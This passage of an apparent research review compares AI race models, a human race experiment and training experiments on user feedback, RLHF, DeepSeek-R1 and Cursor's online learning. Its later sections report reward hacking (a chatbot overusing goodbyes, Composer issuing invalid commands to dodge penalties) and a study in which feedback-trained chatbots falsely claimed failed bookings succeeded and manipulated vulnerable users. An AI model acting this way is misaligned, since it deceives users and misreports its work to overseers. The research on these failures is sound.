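The same formula gives the research share behind the model's main result, that a common rule for all three laboratories would lengthen the period from 18 months to 69. For T = 69, the left-hand side is 53.8. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 1.828 gives 28.9, which squared is about 834. The research share is therefore 50/834 percent, or 0.06 percent, which matches the figure Gan reports.

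In the model, a laboratory that nearly stops capability research, spending only 0.06 percent of its computing power on it, still finishes in under six years. By then its computing power has grown about 2,900-fold, so 0.06 percent of it is more than the laboratory's total at the start. Gan assumes this growth, but it's hard to see who would pay for it at companies whose models had barely improved for years. With slower growth, the common rule would delay the end of the period much longer than 69 months.

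### Why the laboratories race

The laboratories compete for a prize worth half of the industry's final value. Each laboratory's chance of winning depends on how early it arrives relative to the others. If three laboratories are level, each has a one in three chance. If one is a year ahead of both the others, its chance is 55 percent, so arriving first helps a good deal but does not guarantee the prize.

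A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys everyone's stake. In the main scenario, three laboratories racing at full speed have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use for more months.

Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the total danger for a laboratory to accept the delay. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the laboratories' joint payoff, a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough to offset receiving the profits a month later. A racing laboratory requires 8.3 percent. Of this, 0.25 percentage points offset the same delay in profits, and another 0.5 points arise because the laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates. The remaining 7.5 points, roughly, compensate for its lower chance of winning the prize.

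Small changes in the race have large effects. With two laboratories instead of three, each puts only 11 percent of its computing power into research, and the period lasts about 28 months. With four, each puts in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the period lasts under 15 months. Halving the advantage of arriving early lengthens the three-laboratory race to 29 months.

### How much of the difference the contest explains

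Gan's calculations remove the contest by awarding the prize by lottery, so that speed no longer helps. Laboratories then put 0.33 percent of their computing power into research and take 55 months. To remove the shared-danger problem instead, the calculations keep the contest but make each laboratory count all the danger from its own research. Laboratories then put in 3.1 percent and, by the formula, take about 37 months.

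The paper's headline percentages compare probabilities of catastrophe. Months are a better measure for studying what drives the rate of progress, and they can be calculated from the formula.

| Share of the gap between racing and a common rule that removing the contest closes | Catastrophe risk at full speed: 75 percent | Catastrophe risk at full speed: 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Measured in catastrophe probability, contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
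| Measured in catastrophe probability, contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |
| Measured in months, contest removed first | 72% | 49% |
| Measured in months, contest removed second | 63% | 38% |
| Average of the two orders | 68% | 44% |

The top three rows are Gan's results, and the bottom three come from putting the paper's research shares into its arrival-time formula. The order in which the two forces are removed affects the delay in months much less than the probability of catastrophe. Removing either force first eliminates most of the catastrophe risk and leaves little for removing the other to reduce, while the delay keeps growing as research falls towards zero. The assumed danger affects the delay more than the order does. If laboratories face a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the contest accounts for less than half of the difference in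 time, on average.

Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead by moving faster. Rivalry could therefore disappear even if all the companies remained. But the model assumes that three laboratories pooling their findings progress no faster than one laboratory working alone at the same research share. In practice, they would avoid repeating one another's work, which could speed them up.

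### What Gan's model cannot weigh

The size of the contest's effect comes largely from an assumption. Gan had no measurement of how strongly laboratories respond to the chance of winning, so Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The other two reasons for speed supply 0.75 of the required 8.3 percent, so the contest has to supply the rest.

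Real laboratories may have other reasons for doing so much research. Customers may pay more for better AI models, researchers may enjoy the work, and a government may be urging the company on. Fitting the economic model to such a laboratory would attribute the effects of all these reasons to the contest.

The other main numbers (18 months, a 75 percent risk and three companies) are also illustrative. They come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026, which offers them "for the sake of example".

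The model's most serious gap for comparing the two accounts is that laboratories gain nothing from serving customers. In the race between four laboratories, 95 percent of computing power goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety, which leaves none for customers, yet the companies lose no money. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), discusses customers more, but mainly as a source of chips for safety research. New capabilities arrive on schedule if the chips for extra safety research are taken from customers, but later if they are taken from capability research.

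Including revenue could change the result in either direction. Income from current customers gives a developer a reason to use chips to serve them instead of for research. The prospect of selling a better AI model gives it a reason to use more chips for research, even if it is a monopolist. An economic model would need to include both incentives to show whether competition or users contribute more.

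The result also depends on laboratories fearing a catastrophe. If there were no danger, laboratories under a common rule would have no reason to wait and would do as much research as racing ones. Rivalry in this model speeds up research only by keeping laboratories from slowing down when they would prefer to. It changes the pace much less if managers privately think a catastrophe is unlikely. If the risk at full speed were below about 12 percent, laboratories would put more than half their computing power into research even without a contest.

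### Other race models from 2026

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask how far companies go before they stop developing a technology. In their model, two companies advance at the same constant speed, and neither can restart after stopping. Better technology brings more profit, but developing it risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. A company does best to continue while the percentage gain in its future profits is larger than the risk. For example, it would work another month if that raised all later profits by 3 percent and carried a 2 percent risk of disaster.

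A monopolist follows the same rule, so development continues for some time even without a rival. Fudenberg and Koh prove that two competing companies never both stop before a monopolist would. They also find an upper limit on how far competitors go, which is close to the monopolist's stopping point in several standard models of competition. If a rival's progress always cuts a company's profits by the same percentage, whatever the company's own technology, the limit equals the monopolist's stopping point, and competition makes both companies poorer without extending development.

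That result requires each company to see immediately when the other stops, and to trust the other to act rationally. If news of a stop arrives slowly enough, both companies may race until disaster strikes. If each thinks the other will probably never stop, both will certainly race until then. A secretive or distrusted rival therefore affects development much more than an open one.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, models two companies that can speed up, slow down and pause whenever they like. Safety advances at a steady rate, and danger exists only while the leading company's capability is ahead of safety. Both companies race when the danger is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer stable and they can keep pace with safety instead. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last, so two industries with the same technology and profits could develop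 at very different speeds because of what the companies expect of each other. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to maintain, since a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

These findings about openness seem to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that more information increased the danger. The teams in their model choose only once, so they can use what they know about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. Companies that watch each other over time can also respond to a rival's restraint by holding back themselves.

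Like Gan's, both models by Fudenberg and Koh assume that development has no direct cost, so without the danger a monopolist would go as fast as competitors do. This is a limitation because it leaves out the possibility, central to the patent-race models, that a rival makes a company spend more on research than it otherwise would.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, each company divides its resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed. In Gan's model, by contrast, an added laboratory brings its own computing power. A new company that hires its staff away from existing laboratories is closer to the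 first model, and one with a new data centre is closer to Gan's.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, when the market is larger than a critical size, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. A monopolist that expected a net loss from the project would have no reason to pursue it, so this is the clearest case in these models of development that happens only because of rivalry.

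The models also differ on how rivals respond when one company slows down. According to the University of Chicago article, if a company credibly commits to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of what laboratories have at stake, and speed up if it is small. In the main scenario, these tendencies cancel out for small changes. If one laboratory nearly stops its research, the other two reduce the share of computing power they use for research from 50 to 35 percent, which delays them by only two months according to the formula. Gan also expects no slowdown from the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, because it sets no limit on speed and each laboratory would still gain as much from going faster as it did before.

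Analysts at RAND built a similar model in which states weigh the advantage of being first against dangers such as losing control of AI or starting a war. It too suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. All of these models show what rivals would do given particular goals and beliefs, but not whether people in a race behave that way.

### An experiment with paired players

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested this with a game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Each participant ran an imaginary company and played against one other person.

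In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the player's choices that were Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

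These rules give players a strong reason to be slightly less careful than their opponent. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90 percent, a player who chose Unsafe in one of nine rounds would beat an opponent who always chose Safe, at a 10 percent risk of a setback. But if both players always chose Unsafe, each could expect only about 7 units, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher, and people's general willingness to take risks to predict their choices. Neither prediction held up. Participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both the 60 percent and the 90 percent groups, and the gambles they picked in a separate task did not predict how they played.

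The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, although a figure caption in the paper states the reverse. Around 69 percent of this group were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the other two. The difference between the groups in how often they chose Unsafe was not statistically significant in the regressions, which adjusted for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk.

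The positive findings come from unplanned analyses. The clearest is that people responded to their opponent. For a participant who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. However, in the planned analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more inclined to choose Unsafe throughout, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, which narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. The researchers warn against reading these figures as the effect of one move on the next, since both players' choices depend on everything that came before.

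The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis controlled for the participant's first choice in the game, and not significant otherwise (p = 0.11). By contrast, among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose Unsafe again.

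If the effect of falling behind is real, it is the opposite of what Harris and Vickers predicted, which was that laggards would give up. The rules of the game may explain the difference. A player who lost was no worse off for having gone faster, because Unsafe paid more in every round and only winners could suffer a setback. An AI laboratory that has fallen behind, however, has to buy chips and hire people to catch up, and may decide that the chance of winning no longer justifies the expense.

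Every participant faced an opponent under the same rules, so the experiment can show how people react to a rival's actions but not how having a rival changes their behaviour. Testing that would require some participants to play alone for a similar prize, perhaps awarded for reaching a set number of steps before the game ended. If they chose Unsafe about as often as people with opponents did, the payoffs would explain most of the behaviour. Another group could earn money from simulated customers who preferred faster or safer products, which would let researchers compare the effect of users with the effect of a rival.

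## Training experiments with and without human feedback

In training experiments, researchers train a model with and without feedback from users, or stand-ins for them, and compare the results. Unlike the race experiment, which had rivals but no users, these experiments have no rivals. The comparison comes close to the removal test for a driver, though it removes only one training signal rather than a whole channel of influence.

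### How RLHF works

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. Many later methods are variations on its training steps.

The model first writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score r. The scores are meant to predict the choices:

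P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 percent chance of being chosen. If answer A scores 1.1 points higher than answer B, e^(−1.1) is about 0.33, so the chance that people prefer A is 1/1.33, or about 75 percent. With a gap of 2.2 points, that chance is about 90 percent.

The gap therefore measures how reliably people prefer an answer, not how much better it is. Suppose 95 percent of raters like a friendlier tone, while only 60 percent notice that one of two proofs contains a mistake. The friendly answer gets an advantage of 2.9 points and the correct proof gets 0.4. This is one reason to expect a model to learn style more easily than reasoning when it is trained on human preferences.

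In the last step, the developer trains the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Without a limit, the model would drift towards odd text that happens to score well, so the developer subtracts a penalty:

value of an answer = r(answer) − β × ln(new probability / original probability)

Here β sets how strict the penalty is. If β is 0.5 and the new model gives some answer ten times as often as the original did, the penalty is 0.5 × 2.3, or 1.15 points. A reward advantage of 1.1 points would not offset this penalty.

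OpenAI's customers wrote many of the requests used to train InstructGPT, but hired labellers compared the answers.

### What users' conversations contain

Several research groups have since tried to use the judgements of users themselves. Most work with WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT.

These conversations contain less feedback than one might expect. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used an AI model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82 percent expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found that about 36 percent of follow-ups were new attempts at the same request with some feedback, but their category is wider because it includes people clarifying what they had asked for. Someone who writes "make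 it shorter" may be correcting the model or adding a request they have only just thought of.

Some of the feedback is also misleading. People complain when a model refuses a dangerous request, even if the refusal was right. Peng and colleagues found 572 such complaints in a dataset of 186,000 examples, about 0.3 percent of the total, and corrected their labels. Without the corrections, the smaller of their two reward models rated a proper refusal as the better answer only 28.5 percent of the time, compared with 90.4 percent with them.

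### Reasoning or style

Jin and colleagues, working at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in two ways. In the rewriting method, the model revised an unsatisfactory answer in response to the user's complaint, and the researchers then trained it to favour the revision over the original. In the reward method, the model wrote 64 answers to a user's request, and a reward model ranked them using a summary of that user's past preferences.

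The two comparison models make the experiment useful. One rewrote its answers without access to the complaint, and the other used the same reward model without the summary of the user. Both still trained on real users' requests.

| Test (percent, or score for Arena-Hard) | Original model | Trained without user reactions or history | Trained with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rewriting method** | | | |
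| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| Overall quality for the particular user | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| **Reward method** | | | |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 20.9 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 64.4 | 64.3 |
| Fit with the user's preferences | 38.2 | 52.7 | 61.0 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are general tests in which an AI judge compares answers. On both, nearly all the improvement came from training that did not use the users' reactions. The reactions helped noticeably only when the judge scored how well an answer suited a particular person. Without AlpacaEval's correction for length, though, the reactions added 7.5 and 10.1 points, so some of what the models learned may have been to write more.

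The same paper reports that the average score on four reasoning tests, covering mathematics, science and general knowledge, rose from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. That experiment used simulated users because the researchers had no public conversations in which people correct a model's difficult reasoning. The simulated users pointed to a faulty step in a mathematical solution, which human annotators had already marked. The paper doesn't compare the result with a model that rewrote its solutions without hints, so part of the gain may have come from the rewriting itself.

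Simulated users have become a research tool. *UserRL* (2025) trained models in eight simulated settings and found that the models' skills carried over to real users in some evaluations. If simulators become good enough, laboratories will need fewer real users for training, although someone will still have to know how real users behave.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that gets its training signal directly from users' real follow-up messages. The method shows the model the user's next message and calculates how much this changes the probability of each word in the model's earlier answer. For example, a user might ask for a plain yes or no, get a full sentence, and complain. If the probability of the first superfluous word falls from 0.6 to 0.15 after the model sees the complaint, the training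 signal for that word is ln(0.15/0.6), or about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely. An unrelated follow-up hardly changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

In one experiment, four small models were trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for containing feedback. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3 to 51.9 percent on AlpacaEval, from 14.0 to 15.5 on a set of hard prompts that includes mathematics and coding, and from 62.5 to 63.3 on a knowledge test. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the hard prompts. Qwen3-8B's score on the hard prompts also fell slightly when it was trained on a random sample of conversations instead.

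Personal preferences were much easier to teach. When a simulated user wanted short, casual answers, an AI judge preferred the trained model to the original in more than 85 percent of cases after only 50 interactions. This fits how the method works, since it trains a model to do immediately what it could already do after a complaint. That makes the model more reliable or better suited to a particular user, but gives it little help with problems it can't solve even when told it is wrong.

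Peng and colleagues provide the best evidence that users' reactions also carry information about correctness. Their larger reward model, trained on users' follow-ups, scored 69.7 percent on a test of choosing the accurate answer when the wrong one is more attractively written, compared with 62.8 percent for the best of eight conventional reward models. It also came first on a test of factual correctness, but trailed most of the eight on a popular general test, scoring 86.0 percent against the leader's 95.1. The AI model that labelled the feedback may have contributed some of its own judgement. Still, people who use an answer sometimes discover errors that a rater who only reads it may miss.

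### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta has also tried training on users' reactions in a live product, its Meta AI chatbot. Users can attach a heart to a message, and about one message in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the hearts. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, giving this reward no weight, a little or a lot alongside fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to the versions.

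With the heaviest weight, hearts became 28 percent more common, rising from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The answers were about as long as before but more cheerful. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat. Han and colleagues write that the gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with the 16 percent fall they found in this version's helpfulness score. The lighter weight produced 9.7 percent more hearts and a 4 percent fall in helpfulness.

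The heavily trained version also started saying goodbye too often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one in the training data. The share of the chatbot's messages that contained "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. Developers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

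Users' reactions did change the product in this experiment, and quickly. The change was mostly one of personality, and the measured helpfulness went down.

### Manipulation learned from user feedback

Saying goodbye too often is harmless, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that the same kind of training can teach much worse habits. They simulated users with other AI models and repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

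In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and gave a poor rating if the chatbot reported it. After training, the chatbot often claimed the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in. The chatbot learned to encourage them, despite its earlier ordinary safety training.

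Not everyone would reward such a reply, so the researchers repeated the second experiment with only 2 percent of users doing so. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from details about them and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model because they included nobody who resembled the vulnerable users.

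The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up to three quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

All of these users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. The experiments therefore show that user feedback can teach manipulation, but they don't measure how often it does so in products. Google's Gemma 2 models, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters, gave similar results. Williams and colleagues also cite a study with real people, by Wen and others from the same year, in which RLHF made models better at misleading human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Meta's goodbyes are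 a mild case with real users.

None of these experiments involved a competitor, so manipulation, like flattery, can arise from user demand alone.

### Training without raters

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an experiment without human raters. The researchers gave a pretrained model problems in mathematics, coding and logic. A program checked each answer by comparing it with the known solution or running the code on test cases. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for using the required format, but the researchers did not show it how to reason. This training produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

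For every problem, the model wrote 16 answers. The training signal for each was

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, then ignoring the reward for format, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model has nothing to learn from. Problems therefore have to be hard, but not too hard for the model at its current level.

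The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, ending well above the average for human competitors. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and correct its own work. AI models have since scored much higher, but the experiment remains informative because few other things changed during training.

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, in several stages, starting with a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning.

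| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after conversational examples | After reasoning training | After mixed examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, %) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science, %) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (practical coding, %) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
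| IF-Eval (following instructions, %) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers, %) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero was almost as good at mathematics as the final model and better at graduate-level science, but much worse at following instructions and at practical coding. Practical coding is the ability businesses pay for, and rewarding correct answers on competition problems was not enough to produce it. DeepSeek credits much of the later improvement to examples from software engineering and general writing.

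The final stage added rewards for preferred answers. The AlpacaEval score rose by 25.5 points and the AIME score by 1.7. These gains can't be credited to the preference rewards alone, because the same stage continued the training on checkable problems, which probably explains why the programming rating also improved. The preferences came from an earlier DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than directly from people. DeepSeek had it compare answers and kept 66,000 pairs in which it rated one answer clearly higher. Preference training can therefore be done without new human ratings, though the judging model's preferences must have come from its own training.

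The length of training may matter more for the rate of progress than any of these scores. DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only 400 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking. It trained R1-Zero on checked answers for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 answers per problem, or about 5.3 million answers in total. At one minute per answer, a person would need about 89,000 hours to review them. A laboratory with a reliable checker can use more computing power to do more training, but one that relies on ratings soon runs into the limits of the reward model.

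Checkers can have flaws that a model learns to exploit, and many valuable tasks have no checker; Guo and colleagues give writing as an example. They also did little of this training on software engineering, because testing each attempt took too long. These limits determine where technical push can work. Better checkers and faster computers reduce the limits, and building them doesn't require users.

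People don't have to write every problem either. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. A language model can write a short program, run it, and train on predicting the output. The hard part is generating problems that are worth solving, at a level where the model gets some of them right.

### The human input that remains

Training without human feedback still depends on text that people wrote. DeepSeek pretrained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion fragments of text from web pages and electronic books. The text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which Guo and colleagues think allowed the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. On this view, users' complaints and automatic checking both build on ability the model already has, but checking millions of attempts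 lets a developer extract much more of it.

Some of those web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek's training data still included traces of other people's interactions with AI. A laboratory with no users of its own can therefore benefit from its competitors' users.

People also chose the problems, supplied correct answers and wrote test cases. For more practical work, developers need environments, each consisting of a task, the software in which the model attempts it and a procedure for scoring the result. For example, an accountant might write an exercise in which the model looks for errors planted in a company's books, and include a list of those errors for scoring. When a program can't score the result, an expert can write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer must cover, and another AI model grades the answer against it.

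The accountant can write such a task in advance without ever seeing the model, so this work is not human-AI interaction in any useful sense. Rating a model's answers is interaction, and only this kind of work supports the interaction account, even though both may appear in the same budget and involve the same people.

### Paid experts and users

Paid experts know things that users usually don't. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash doesn't know what the rash is, so they can tell whether the reply is clear and kind, but it takes someone like a dermatologist to tell whether it is right. Programmers are an exception among users, because they can run the chatbot's code and see if it works.

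User feedback has the advantage of coming from many different people. Jin and colleagues compared data from 1,268 users with the same amount of data from ten users, and the larger group produced a better model. Peng and colleagues found the same for reward models. User reactions also cost a company nothing extra, whereas it pays for every expert judgement. But user ratings are easier for a model to manipulate. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model in training usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, but it can adapt to a user whose history is part of its input.

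*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted the characters to keep people engaged, and no program can check whether a character is good company. If users' reactions are the best training signal for any AI product, they should be for this one.

Meta used the choices of trained annotators as its main reward because users' behaviour remained too noisy even after heavy filtering. The researchers tried to predict five kinds of user reaction and kept two, a thumbs-up and a reply within ten minutes. They used these only to select training examples. Nie and colleagues call the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

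The annotators did much of their work on real conversations from the product, so users provided the situations and paid people judged the answers, much as with InstructGPT four years earlier. For its preference data, DeepSeek similarly took requests from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share them, but it used an AI model as the judge. A laboratory that lost its users' ratings could replace many of them with ratings from paid people or AI judges. It would find it harder to replace the users' requests, which show what people want from the model and where it fails.

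Training with and without human feedback may be harder to distinguish for agents that use software tools. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) presents a system that trains an agent on whatever follows each of its actions, such as a user's correction, an error message or a change on the screen. Such an agent improves through use, but how much of the improvement should count as human-AI interaction depends on how much of the training signal came from the person rather than the computer.

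### From experiments to laboratories

These experiments show what a training signal can do, but not how much laboratories rely on it. Most of the work on user conversations used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones. It also used old conversations. The WildChat answers that Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the users were correcting mistakes that the model in training might never have made. Jin and colleagues expect much larger gains from a model that keeps learning from its own conversations, but have not tested this.

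The small gains in reasoning could therefore understate how much a frontier laboratory benefits from its users, especially programmers. They could also overstate the benefit, since a few thousand corrections may help a weak model more than a strong one. R1-Zero shows that a model can make large gains in mathematics without user feedback, but a laboratory might still make faster progress if it used feedback as well.

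For a fair comparison, researchers would train three copies of one strong pretrained model with the same amount of computing power. One copy would train on users' reactions, another on expert-written tasks with automatic checks, and the third on a mixture of the two. They would then test all three on new tasks, some with checkable answers and some without. A frontier laboratory could do this with data it already has, but an outside group could not, because it lacks at least one of the user conversations, the expert tasks and the computing power, and usually lacks all three.

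## Deployed products: whether more users make a more capable model

Companies with popular products can run experiments that outside researchers cannot. They see how millions of people react to their current models, and they can train on those reactions. Many executives and investors think this gives the largest company a growing lead, because more users produce more data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. If this loop is strong, people's use of AI affects how fast capability grows as well as a chatbot's personality.

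### The economics of the loop

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, 2020) compares this loop with learning by doing, the older idea that a factory's costs fall as it gains experience. Customer data mostly make people willing to pay more for a product, rather than making it cheaper to produce. A company can also use one customer's data to improve the product for that customer while they are still using it.

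Hagiu and Wright (2023) distinguish across-user learning, in which everyone's data improve the product for everyone, from within-user learning, in which a customer's data improve it only for that customer. A chatbot that remembers how one programmer likes to name variables is an example of within-user learning. That programmer may be reluctant to switch to another chatbot, but the model is no better at programming. A company can therefore gain a commercial advantage from its users' data without making its model more capable.

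Hagiu and Wright doubt that the loop is usually strong. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, they write that people mostly "grossly overestimate the advantage that data confers". In their policy article *Data-enabled learning*, they add that the effect tends to be weaker than ordinary network effects, such as those of a telephone network, where each new subscriber directly gives the others someone else to call.

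A feedback loop between user growth and model improvement can exist without sustaining itself. Suppose, for illustration, that an advertising campaign brings a chatbot 10 percent more users. Their data improve the chatbot enough to attract another 2 percent, whose data attract another 0.4 percent, and so on. The total gain is 10 + 2 + 0.4 + ..., or 12.5 percent, so the loop adds a quarter to the original gain and then fades out. It would keep growing only if each round brought in at least as many new users as the one before.

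How much each round adds depends partly on the shape of the learning curve, one of the factors in Hagiu and Wright's model. Suppose a model trained on a million examples fails at 100 of 1,000 tasks, and every tenfold increase in data removes a fifth of its failures. With 10 million examples it fails at 80 tasks, and with 100 million at 64. To get down to about 51, the company would need another 900 million examples. A rival with a tenth of the company's data would have only 25% more failures.

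A lasting lead also requires that old data go out of date, since otherwise a rival could eventually collect enough. Rivals must also be unable to buy similar data or copy the improved product. Customers' expectations can widen the lead in data, because people may choose the leading chatbot today if they expect it to keep improving fastest.

### Learning from accepted code

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has published unusually detailed accounts of such a loop. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the model handled over 400 million requests a day, which gave Cursor many acceptances and rejections to learn from.

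In a simplified version of the training method, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. At a 10 percent chance, the average reward falls to -0.15, and the model should show nothing. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

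The method requires users' reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version don't show what the current one would do. Cursor therefore released a new version to users and collected data for the next training step every 1.5 to 2 hours. Most other developers at the time released new models every few months.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they now accepted about 30 of every 79, and the number they rejected fell from 70 to 49. The model had mainly become better at withholding bad suggestions, which was a real improvement because programmers wasted less time on them.

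Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, retrains the model, and tests the new version for faults before releasing it.

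Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions. Edits remained in the user's code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages became 3.13 percent less common, and delays fell by 10.3 percent. If 80 of every 100 edits had remained before, about 82 would remain afterwards. Small gains could add up over many cycles, but they do not report how the gains grew over time or whether the model could solve harder problems.

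Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model gave an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by giving invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor's engineers noticed both problems and changed the reward. They expect real users to expose such tricks sooner than a simulated test would, because users want the work done.

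Developers still train models like Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues use live data mostly because a programmer is harder to simulate than a computer, which suggests that users are most useful for teaching the model how to work with users.

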